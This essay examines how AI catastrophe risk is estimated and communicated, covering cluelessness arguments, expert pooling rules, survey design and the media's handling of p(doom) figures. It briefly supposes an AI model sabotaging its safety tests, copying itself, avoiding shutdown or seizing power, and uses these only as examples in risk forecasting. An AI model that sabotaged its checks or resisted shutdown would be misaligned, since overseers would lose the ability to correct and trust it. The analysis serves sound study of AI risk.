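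DiGiovanni therefore concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other because of its total consequences. He says such a preference requires you to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to work through every consequence, would give that action a higher expected value. The conclusion applies to people who care equally about everyone affected, however distant. A government concerned only with its citizens over the next thirty years has far fewer unimagined consequences to worry about, though it may still be unsure whether a pause would help those citizens.

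### Can you act on a best guess?

In the summer of 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, held a competition for critiques of this argument. The Forum's *CFP* names Macroscopic Ventures as the funder of the prizes. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition attracted 76 entries. The judges awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld another of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. That is weak evidence for the argument, since the judges were DiGiovanni himself, Mogensen, and Jesse Clifton, who had helped to develop it.

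The most common reply is that people should act as if their probabilities were exact. Soares, like Ramsey, points out that people have to choose anyway. DiGiovanni answers, much as Kaplan did, that having to choose is no reason to think one option has better consequences.

Lewis and Carl Shulman argue that exact credences lead to better decisions. DiGiovanni asks what "better" means. If it means better average results across a set of problems, someone has to decide how much each kind of problem counts, and those weights amount to an exact probability distribution. *The Learning Trap*, a competition entry that simulates agents with precise and imprecise beliefs, has the same difficulty. A simulation can show which agent does better in the worlds its designer chose, but not how closely those worlds resemble ours.

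Lewis has a stronger argument. Forecasters' best guesses about hard geopolitical questions do better than chance, so he expects guesses about which actions help to be at least slightly better than chance too. If hunches like "a pause lowers the risk" were right 51% of the time, and the possible benefits and harms were equally large, following them would do slightly more good than harm on average.

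DiGiovanni replies that a hunch about the distant future might reflect something other than the truth, such as which possibilities you happened to think of. It could then be wrong more often than right. If you can't tell whether such hunches are right more or less than half the time, yours can't break the tie.

DiGiovanni has little evidence that such hunches do worse than chance. He cites research in which undergraduates made worse forecasts than random guessing, and other studies in which people were overconfident about the stock market. But he also quotes Philip Tetlock, a leading forecasting researcher, who found that experts' accuracy declined toward chance, not below it, about five years ahead. If your hunch about a pause is somewhere between worthless and slightly useful, you lose nothing in expectation by following it. DiGiovanni therefore needs to show that bias could plausibly make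 the hunch misleading, not just uninformative.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out that people can't list every consequence of ordinary decisions either, yet nobody thinks they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that in ordinary life people understand the relevant mechanisms and have often succeeded before, and that they should suspend judgment only when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

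Jim Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear when understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. He also rejects the most radical version of the argument, which holds that no situation, however contrived, would justify a preference. It is hard to tell whether our understanding of a pause is too coarse, because people have some experience of regulating dangerous technologies but none of halting AI development and seeing what happens to the risk of extinction.

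The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks it is obvious that some actions have better total consequences than others, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can see this directly, because it requires weighing up the consequences, and there are too many for an intuition about the total to be reliable.

That is a reasonable answer for bednets and Make-A-Wish, but his conclusion covers every pair of actions. It implies that nobody is justified, on the basis of total consequences, in preferring careful safety research to deliberately building the most dangerous AI possible. He can condemn building that AI on other grounds, but many people will think its likely consequences are the main thing wrong with it, and they may reasonably be more confident of that than of his premises.

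Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) considers a practical response to this argument. If the argument is right, you have no good reason to choose any action over any other, so you lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. Crisford acknowledges that DiGiovanni has a convincing answer. You may have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion, and if the argument is right, you should act on those. The practical response therefore works only for someone who cares only about total consequences.

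### Setting distant effects aside

You could instead base decisions on the effects you can judge and ignore the rest, an approach known as bracketing. If this is legitimate, you can still justify near-term decisions, and DiGiovanni says altruists should then arguably prioritize near-term causes.

An essay that shared second place in the competition, written under the name Impartial Partially, defends a version that starts with individuals. It favours an action that is better for someone and worse for nobody, leaving out people for whom you can't tell whether the action is better or worse. Aldred and Tremlett quote DiGiovanni's doubts about how much guidance this would give. Donating bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the overall effect is unclear again. You could ignore everyone in the far future, but then you would need a reason to treat them differently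 from the children the bednets protect.

### Alternatives to maximality

The winning entry, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* by Elliott Thornley (2026), accepts sets of probabilities but argues that they justify more preferences than DiGiovanni allows. The weaker safety measure in the earlier example shows how. It costs 6 units and cuts the probability of catastrophe, p, by a quarter, so its expected loss is 6 + 750p. Suppose the government instead tosses a coin to decide between doing nothing and buying the original measure. Its expected loss is then

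½ × 1,000p + ½ × (10 + 500p) = 5 + 750p

The coin toss is one unit better than the weaker measure at every probability, so the government can justifiably prefer it. Under standard assumptions, if an option isn't best under any probability in the set, some such lottery beats it. Thornley therefore suggests excluding those options and choosing one that is better than every other option under at least one probability.

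In his comments on the entry, which Aldred and Tremlett reproduce, Clifton calls this a neat argument but thinks that being best under a single probability is very weak support for an action. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one probability but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

It is also hard to tell which options to exclude. Thornley proposed a test, but later conceded that it can fail when an option is sometimes tied for best and never the sole best. Suppose you can choose a bet that pays $100 if a claim is true, a bet that pays $100 if it is false, or $50 for certain. The $50 is never better than both bets, but no lottery between the bets beats it. Thornley instead proposed asking whether ideal reflection could lead you to judge an option best, which is much harder to answer. Whichever test is used, the rule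 can't decide between pausing and not pausing in the earlier example, because each is the sole best option somewhere in the range.

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding (2026) proposes replacing maximality's yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how strongly an option is justified. One of his suggested measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If not pausing counts as zero, the expected benefit of a pause runs from −0.1d to 0.3d. The midpoint is 0.1d and the half-width is 0.2d, so the score is 0.5 in favour of pausing. After the extra signatures, it rises to about 0.62. At a score of 1, the bottom of the range reaches zero and maximality stops permitting both options.

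This has the advantage that weak evidence always makes some difference. But Clifton doubts that people's ranges are definite enough to support a score. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* points out that, on DiGiovanni's view, 42% to 66% might describe the person's beliefs about a pause just as well as 45% to 65% does. With that range, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.33, which still favours a pause but less strongly. However, whether the score favours a pause depends on the midpoint, and DiGiovanni sees no more reason to trust the midpoint than any other number in the range.

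### A judgment about the evidence, or a refusal to judge?

DiGiovanni, Soares and Lewis could all agree that the person considering a pause has serious reasons on each side, no reliable method for combining them, and a slight inclination to say that a pause would lower the risk. DiGiovanni treats her statement "I can't rank these" as a judgment about the evidence, which she reached by examining it and which better evidence could change. Soares and Lewis would say that she has already ranked them, however tentatively, and is refusing to use that ranking.

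DiGiovanni wants a reason to trust that inclination before it counts, while Lewis thinks the success of similar guesses elsewhere is reason enough. A record of how often such inclinations about existential risk turn out to be right would help settle the disagreement, but nobody has one.

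## Combining experts who disagree

Because nobody has a track record on existential risk, a government that wants a probability of AI catastrophe has to ask several experts and decide how to use their answers. The sceptics whom Lohn cites gave 0.1%, and the concerned group gave 25%. The ordinary average of the two is 12.6%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, as Bates did for his headline result, gives 1.8%. The government could also skip the averaging and use a range of 0.1% to 25%.

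Any of these could be a fair summary, but they can lead to different decisions. In the earlier example, the measure that halves the probability of catastrophe is worth buying if that probability is above 2%. A government would buy it if it used the mean, but not if it used the geometric mean. If it used the range, the maximality rule would permit either choice.

### Eight weeks of argument

The two figures come from an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and 11 concerned specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and people in the effective altruism community had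 recommended the concerned group. The institute picked participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart experts usually are.

The forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whose views are otherwise close to the concerned group's, said he considers extinction perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

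The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The arguments explain little of even that small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they kept disagreeing.

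The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Jhrosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

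Evidence could still change the participants' minds. At least half of each group had a question whose answer would shift their estimate about as much as in this example: a concerned participant at 25% would drop to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. But the groups cared about different questions, so evidence that moved one group would often not move the other. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics were waiting for lethal technologies or a demonstration of AI seeking power.

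Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The mean of those two figures is 35% and the geometric mean of the odds is 34.8%, so the choice of average hardly matters here.

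According to Lohn, the researchers concluded in a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis* that alternatives to ordinary probability, including the ones he recommends, deserve more weight. That conclusion is reasonable, given how little two months of argument changed, but a new way of expressing uncertainty won't by itself show which group is right.

### Pooling two probabilities

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one number or range. If two experts give probabilities p₁ and p₂, and you give them weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the ordinary mean is

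p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

The geometric method works with odds, o = p/(1 − p), and gives

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂

For a yes-or-no question this is the same as what statisticians call logarithmic pooling. Finally, if each expert started from the same odds o₀ and then saw evidence that the other didn't, you can use Bayes' rule to add their evidence together:

o = o₁ × o₂ / o₀

The table applies these, with equal weights, to the two groups and to two experts from Lohn's brief, who give 15% and 20%.

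| Method | 15% and 20% | 0.1% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.5% | 12.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 17.4% | 1.8% |
| Range | 15% to 20% | 0.1% to 25% |
| Separate evidence, both started at 50% | 4.2% | 0.03% |
| Separate evidence, both started at 1% | 81% | 3.2% |

The combined estimate is 81%, well above the experts' own 15% and 20%, because each expert raised their estimate on evidence the other lacks. Suppose both began at 1%. One studied how AI models behave in tests and rose to 15%, and the other studied how governments handle emergencies and rose to 20%. Each found strong evidence for catastrophe, so someone who had seen all of it should be more worried than either of them. If both had begun at 50%, the same answers would mean that each had found reassuring evidence, and someone who had seen all of it should be less worried than either.

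You can't combine experts' estimates as independent evidence without knowing what probability each expert started from, which surveys seldom record. The experts' evidence also has to be separate, which is rarely true for AI catastrophe because they read the same papers and often one another's estimates. Participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, for example, received a list of seven earlier figures for AI, four of which were exactly 5%.

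AI models are an even clearer case of forecasters who aren't independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what humans have written. The models' agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. Combining three answers of 10% as if they were independent would give 93% if you assume each model started at 1% before considering any evidence, and 0.1% if you assume each started at 50%.

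When experts have seen roughly the same evidence and read it differently, some kind of average makes more sense. The ordinary mean is right if you think one of them has the correct probability and you can't tell which, for the same reason it was right within one person's model. The higher figure largely determines the mean. If the sceptics had said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the mean would still be about 12.5%.

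If the low estimate were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 1.8% to 0.6%. Such a large change is uncomfortable because hardly anyone could explain why they believe 0.1% and not 0.01%. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, unless another expert answers 100%, in which case the mean is undefined. Answers ranged from 0% to 100% in the survey of AI researchers from which Kauk took the question.

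When there are more than two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can also change a probability that the experts agree on. Suppose one expert gives 1% to extinction and 24% to permanent disempowerment, and another gives 24% and 1%. Both think there is a 25% chance of one or the other. Pooling the three outcomes (extinction, disempowerment and neither) logarithmically lowers that chance to 11.6%, while the ordinary mean keeps it at 25%.

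Reporting a range doesn't require weighting the experts or guessing their starting probabilities. But the two most extreme estimates determine the range. Adding an expert can widen it but never narrow it, so a survey of thousands of people will usually produce a range close to 0% to 100%.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

The geometric method has one advantage. Suppose again that researchers catch a model sabotaging its safety tests, which everyone considers four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. With the geometric method, you get the same result whether you pool the groups' probabilities and then update, or let each group update and then pool.

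| Method | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 36.5% | 28.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.8% | 6.8% |

A pooling method is externally Bayesian if pooling the experts' probabilities and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. Lohn gives this property as a reason to prefer logarithmic pooling to averaging, but he describes it as meaning that the order in which you combine the experts doesn't matter. He writes that averaging A with B and then with C gives a different answer from averaging A with C, averaging B with C, and then averaging the results. Both procedures actually give the same answer, which is 37.5% if A, B and C give 10%, 20% and 60%. The mistake doesn't affect his calculations, but the property he describes gives no reason to choose one method over the other.

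Even the correct property is a weaker argument than it seems. The mean gives two different answers because it keeps the weights equal after the discovery. The concerned group thought such a discovery more likely than the sceptics did, so it should get more weight afterwards. If the discovery had an 80% chance of happening when a catastrophe was coming and a 20% chance when it wasn't, updating the weights by Bayes' rule gives the concerned group 64% of the total, and both answers are then 36.5%.

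The property also applies only when everyone agrees how strongly the evidence points to catastrophe, and the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about this. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics generally wanted to see a dangerous capability demonstrated.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

All of these methods start with one probability from each expert. Lohn thinks this is too little information. His extra questions about the evidence on each side give two more numbers, and he treats what is left over as ignorance.

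Lohn's half-seen die shows one star and two blank sides, and its other three sides are hidden. He writes the weights for a star, against a star and for ignorance as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which adds up to 1. Belief is the weight for a claim, here 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the weight against it, here 4/6. The gap between them is the ignorance. If you saw every side of the die, the gap would close, and Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

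The mathematics comes from evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It suits evidence from witnesses. In Lohn's example, Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. If she is unreliable, you have learned nothing, which is different from learning that he is innocent. The triplet for his guilt is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2], with a Belief of 80% and a Plausibility of 100%.

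Now Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one murderer, the witnesses can't both be right. Multiplying their reliabilities gives a weight of 0.60 to both being reliable, 0.20 to only Mrs Peacock, 0.15 to only Miss Scarlett, and 0.05 to neither. Evidence theorists disagree about what to do with the 0.60, which is assigned to an impossible case. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so the Belief that Mustard did it is 0.20/0.40 = 50%. Ronald Yager's later rule counts it as ignorance, so the Belief stays at 20%.

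For AI catastrophe, let each expert's triplet be [C, N, I], for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. The conflict between two experts is

K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

and the combined weight for catastrophe, before any scaling, is

C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂

The weight against catastrophe has the same form, with N in place of C. Dempster's rule divides each weight, including the shared ignorance I₁I₂, by 1 − K. Yager's rule adds K to the shared ignorance and leaves the other weights unchanged.

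Lohn applies both rules to his experts, whose estimates are 15% and 20%. If the first expert's remaining 85% is ignorance, the triplet is [0.15, 0, 0.85]. If it is evidence against catastrophe, the triplet is [0.15, 0.85, 0]. An analyst who treats it as evidence against catastrophe but considers the expert only 30% reliable would multiply the evidence by 0.3 and assign the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7]. The table shows the combined Belief and Plausibility for each reading.

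| Reading of the remainder | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | 32% to 100% | 32% to 100% |
| All evidence against | 4.2% | 3% to 32% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | 7.8% to 58% | 7.6% to 59% |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so there is no conflict and the rules agree. In the second, neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance. Dempster's rule gives a single number, while Yager's rule turns the conflict of 0.29 into ignorance. In the last row, most of the weight was already on ignorance, so how the rules treat the small conflict makes little difference.

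Both rules assume that the experts have separate evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends pooling the triplets logarithmically. In the 30% case this gives about [0.05, 0.25, 0.70], or a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 75%.

### What is wrong with the triplets

Asking about the evidence on each side is better than the arithmetic that follows, because many different triplets give the same probability. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula C/(C + N), so the concerned group's 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first triplet describes people who have all the information they need and think catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the second describes people who know almost nothing.

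Lohn points out that the two groups could even have the same Belief, 0.05%. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would disagree only about the case against catastrophe. He doubts this happened, since each group had its own arguments. But nobody asked them the extra questions, so an analyst can't recover the triplets from their answers.

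Worse, the conversion formula turns slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it, [0.01, 0, 0.99], into a probability of 100%. For the die, Lohn's formula gives 1/3, while even odds for each hidden side gave 5/12. This conflicts with his claim that the formula in effect treats ignorance as even odds.

Lohn's measure of conflict can be above zero even when experts agree exactly. Two experts who both hold [0.15, 0.85, 0] have a conflict of 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255. His experts at 15% and 20% had a conflict of 0.29, most of which would have remained if they had given identical answers. Yager's rule turns all of this conflict into ignorance.

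Dempster's rule has a different hidden assumption. When there is no ignorance, it gives 4.2%, the same as Bayes' rule with a starting probability of 50%. Lohn explains the low figure by saying that both experts supplied evidence against catastrophe, but that is true only if 50% was the natural starting point. The earlier table shows that with a starting probability of 1%, the same two experts supplied evidence for catastrophe, and the result was 81%.

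Under Yager's rule, the result depends on the order in which you combine the experts. Suppose Ana and Carl are certain of catastrophe and Ben is certain there will be none. If you combine Ana with Ben first, the rule turns their total conflict into total ignorance, and adding Carl then gives certainty of catastrophe. If you combine Ana with Carl first and then add Ben, the result is total ignorance.

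The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is a paradox that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published, using doctors and diagnoses. In a version about AI, one expert gives 99% to AI progress stalling and 1% to catastrophe, while the other gives 99% to AI making everyone rich and 1% to catastrophe. Each gives zero to the outcome the other thinks most likely. Catastrophe is the only outcome that both consider possible, so after you discard the conflict, its combined probability is 100%, even though each expert gave it only 1%.

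A defender of Dempster's rule can reply that this result is correct if both experts are infallible, and that the mistake was to treat them as infallible. If we treat each expert as 90% reliable, the rule gives catastrophe a Belief of 1% and a Plausibility of about 6%, which is sensible. Multiplying ordinary probabilities leads to the same paradox, so the problem isn't specific to evidence theory. But the example shows how much the answer can depend on a reliability figure that somebody has to make up.

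Lohn admits that some combinations give paradoxical results and calls the variety of rules "an important shortcoming". He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. His case rests on clarity, and he has a point. An expert who says "25%, with little evidence on either side" tells a government how little evidence there is, which "25%" alone does not, but the expert can say this without using Dempster's rule.

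The theory doesn't help much with the original two groups. If you treat everything that isn't evidence for catastrophe as evidence against it, Yager's rule gives a range of 0.03% to 25%, which is nearly the range between the two groups' own figures. It still includes the 2% at which the safety measure becomes worth buying.

Jackson, Lohn and colleagues call combining expert judgment with other evidence in a principled way an open problem. They also suggest looking for agreement on how precautions rank. Two risk models may give very different estimates of the damage and still rank three precautions in the same order, which is enough for many decisions. People can also disagree about a probability and still agree on the response. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response, since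 both were "too damn high".

### What the current surveys ask

Most published figures come from larger groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers LEAP's ninth wave of forecasts, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The report defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period.

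In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in which leading AI models search the web, read sources and make new forecasts every week. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the results for 10 September and LEAP's overall figure for 2050.

The largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is older. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The figures for the 1,321 who answered the question about extinction come from Kauk.

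| Who answered | When | Outcome | By | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity | 2050 | 2% | – |
| AIRO's four AI models | September 2026 | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2050 | 6% | about 5% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
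| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% | 16.2% |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | The same | No date | 10% | 10.2% |

The safety leaders' median is twelve times that of LEAP's experts, but the two groups answered different questions. The safety leaders' question covered another 50 years and didn't mention AI, so nuclear war and pandemics counted too. It also included disempowerment, which doesn't require anyone to die. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The organisers had invited people who already work on these dangers, and they acknowledged that the sample probably leans towards concern. Some of the gap surely reflects a real difference in how worried the two groups are, but the figures don't show how much.

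The definition of the outcome can matter more than the choice of experts. LEAP's median expert gives a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, but a 62% chance of a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For the smaller disaster, superforecasters estimate 70% and the public 35%.

Wording affects the answers even when the subject stays the same. In Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Respondents were also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when the same would be true of every occupation. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, though it is hard to see how one could come 69 years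 before the other.

People who quote these figures don't always check how they were defined. The institute's announcement of AIRO describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although he specified neither extinction nor a date. This makes him look far more alarmed than the LEAP experts, but he never answered the question they were asked.

Another recent study produced much higher estimates than LEAP, whose experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which people can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that they saw about a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill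 millions.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. LEAP's threshold of ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, so a disaster could kill millions and still fall far short of it. *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of the Delphi study, says the study's "business as usual" scenario assumes no additional measures against AI risks. The summary also reports means, while LEAP reports medians. Among the AI researchers, the mean was more than three times the median.

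### What a median hides

The median is the answer with as many people above it as below it. The AI researchers' median of 5% would be the same if everyone above it had said 6%, or if they had all said 90%. The middle 90% of their actual answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The choice between the median and the mean can change a decision. In an earlier example, a measure that would certainly prevent a catastrophe was worth buying if the probability of catastrophe was above 8%. The researchers' median is below that threshold, but their mean of 16.2% is above it. If you think each researcher is equally likely to be right, the mean is the better guide to whether to buy the measure.

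But the mean gives careless answers a lot of influence. If one respondent in twenty misreads the question and types 100%, the mean rises by almost five percentage points, while the median barely moves. We can't tell from the survey whether the researchers who answered above 70% had thought more or less carefully than the others. Reporting both the mean and the median at least lets readers see that the choice between them matters.

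AIRO's headline figure has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It is the unweighted median of four models' forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. At the 2050 horizon, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median would still be 6% if Opus 5 had forecast 0.01%. Opus 5's forecast is also below the LEAP experts' 2%, so the headline "AI models are more worried than experts" is not true of every model. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, which makes their forecasts even less like four separate opinions.

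Adding experts' median estimates for separate causes can also give the wrong total. Suppose three experts each see a 12% chance of catastrophe but disagree about the cause. The first gives 10% to misaligned AI and 1% each to terrorism and war. The second gives 10% to terrorism and the third gives 10% to war, and both give 1% to each of the other causes. The median for each cause is 1%, so adding the medians gives 3%, a quarter of the 12% that every expert gave. Means don't have this problem, as long as the causes don't overlap.

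A single pooled number can also hide what the experts agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts what they would expect under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
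|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts might agree that the risk for 2050 is 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is not, treating these as the only two scenarios for simplicity. If one thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance and the other thinks it has a 90% chance, their overall probabilities are 1.4% and 4.6%. They disagree only about how fast AI will improve, though in a survey they would appear to disagree about how dangerous it is. By 2030 they will know which of them was right about the speed of progress.

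## Stating the risk to the public and to regulators

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger gave his figure of ">10% within the next decade" in a reply agreeing with him. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios, and Hubinger's figure reached many people who had never heard of p(doom) and did not know how such estimates are made. How they understood it depended partly on how journalists reworded it.

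### How one estimate became several

Hubinger's statement included an outcome, a lower bound on its probability and a period, and several outlets reported all three. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, put both the bound and the decade in a headline. Fortune (2026) quoted the sentence and spelled out the ">" symbol as "greater than". The BBC also reported all three, judging by the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

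Other outlets changed Hubinger's estimate. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, kept the lower bound but omitted the ten-year period. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept the ten years in her headline but omitted "more than". Her opening sentence omitted both and added "without proper safeguards", though she quotes Hubinger correctly later. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, changed the figure to a "non-zero chance", which could mean one in a billion. Axios opened a story with the warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

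That last change is easy to miss. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger "within the next decade", so they meant different periods. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, and a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over ten years.

Adding "without proper safeguards" also changes the claim, because Hubinger attached no such condition to his figure. If there is an even chance that companies will have adequate safeguards, and these would remove the risk entirely, then a 10% risk without safeguards is a 5% risk overall.

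Dropping "more than" turns a lower bound into a point estimate. The change matters little if Hubinger had 12% in mind, but a great deal if he had 40% in mind. Headline writers could have shortened a range too, by reporting only the end they found more striking.

Axios compares the public's reaction to that of passengers who hear Boeing's head of safety announce, before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison fits in one respect, because Hubinger was also talking about systems that don't exist yet. But Boeing's engineers could explain which part might fail and how often similar parts had failed before.

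### What is the number for?

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that anyone can produce a sensible estimate. He describes Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but this is not much use when the event is human extinction. He also quotes Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. According to Scribner, Hinton had said more bluntly on CNN a few weeks earlier that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

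Harford then asks what the forecasts are meant to achieve. Some predictions are small talk, and others are bids for attention or reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had little success with a method based on Newton's physics but did very well by advertising the predictions that came true. When King Louis XI was about to have his astrologer killed, the astrologer predicted his own death three days before the king's. Harford suspects that AI companies benefit from the attention, while people forget about nuclear war and pandemics.

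A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount what someone says, but here it is hard to know in which direction to adjust. Some people called Hubinger's post fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, while others called it a blunder. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers are more frightened in private than they admit to the press.

Harford's best argument is that even an accurate number can be useless. A maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government can't tell from either "10%" or "5% to 20%" whether the risk is a terrorist with an AI-designed virus or an AI that seizes power, and it would prepare for these differently. The argument is a reason to say more than a probability, whether that probability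 is a number or a range.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own p(doom) Shendruk lists as above 95%, has similar complaints. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he asks for the probability of doom given particular actions, because he thinks p(doom) works in practice as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He adds that people who give the same number may expect completely different things to happen, and that most people lack the training to give a meaningful number.

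Shendruk is harsher and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Because the figure looks just like a statistic based on records, she thinks readers end up trusting the speaker's reputation instead of a method. A speaker can reduce this danger by labelling the figure as a personal judgment, as Hubinger did when he wrote "I personally think".

She also argues that averaging experts' answers only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". This overstates the problem, because averaging removes some of the errors that differ between experts, though it can't remove an error they all share.

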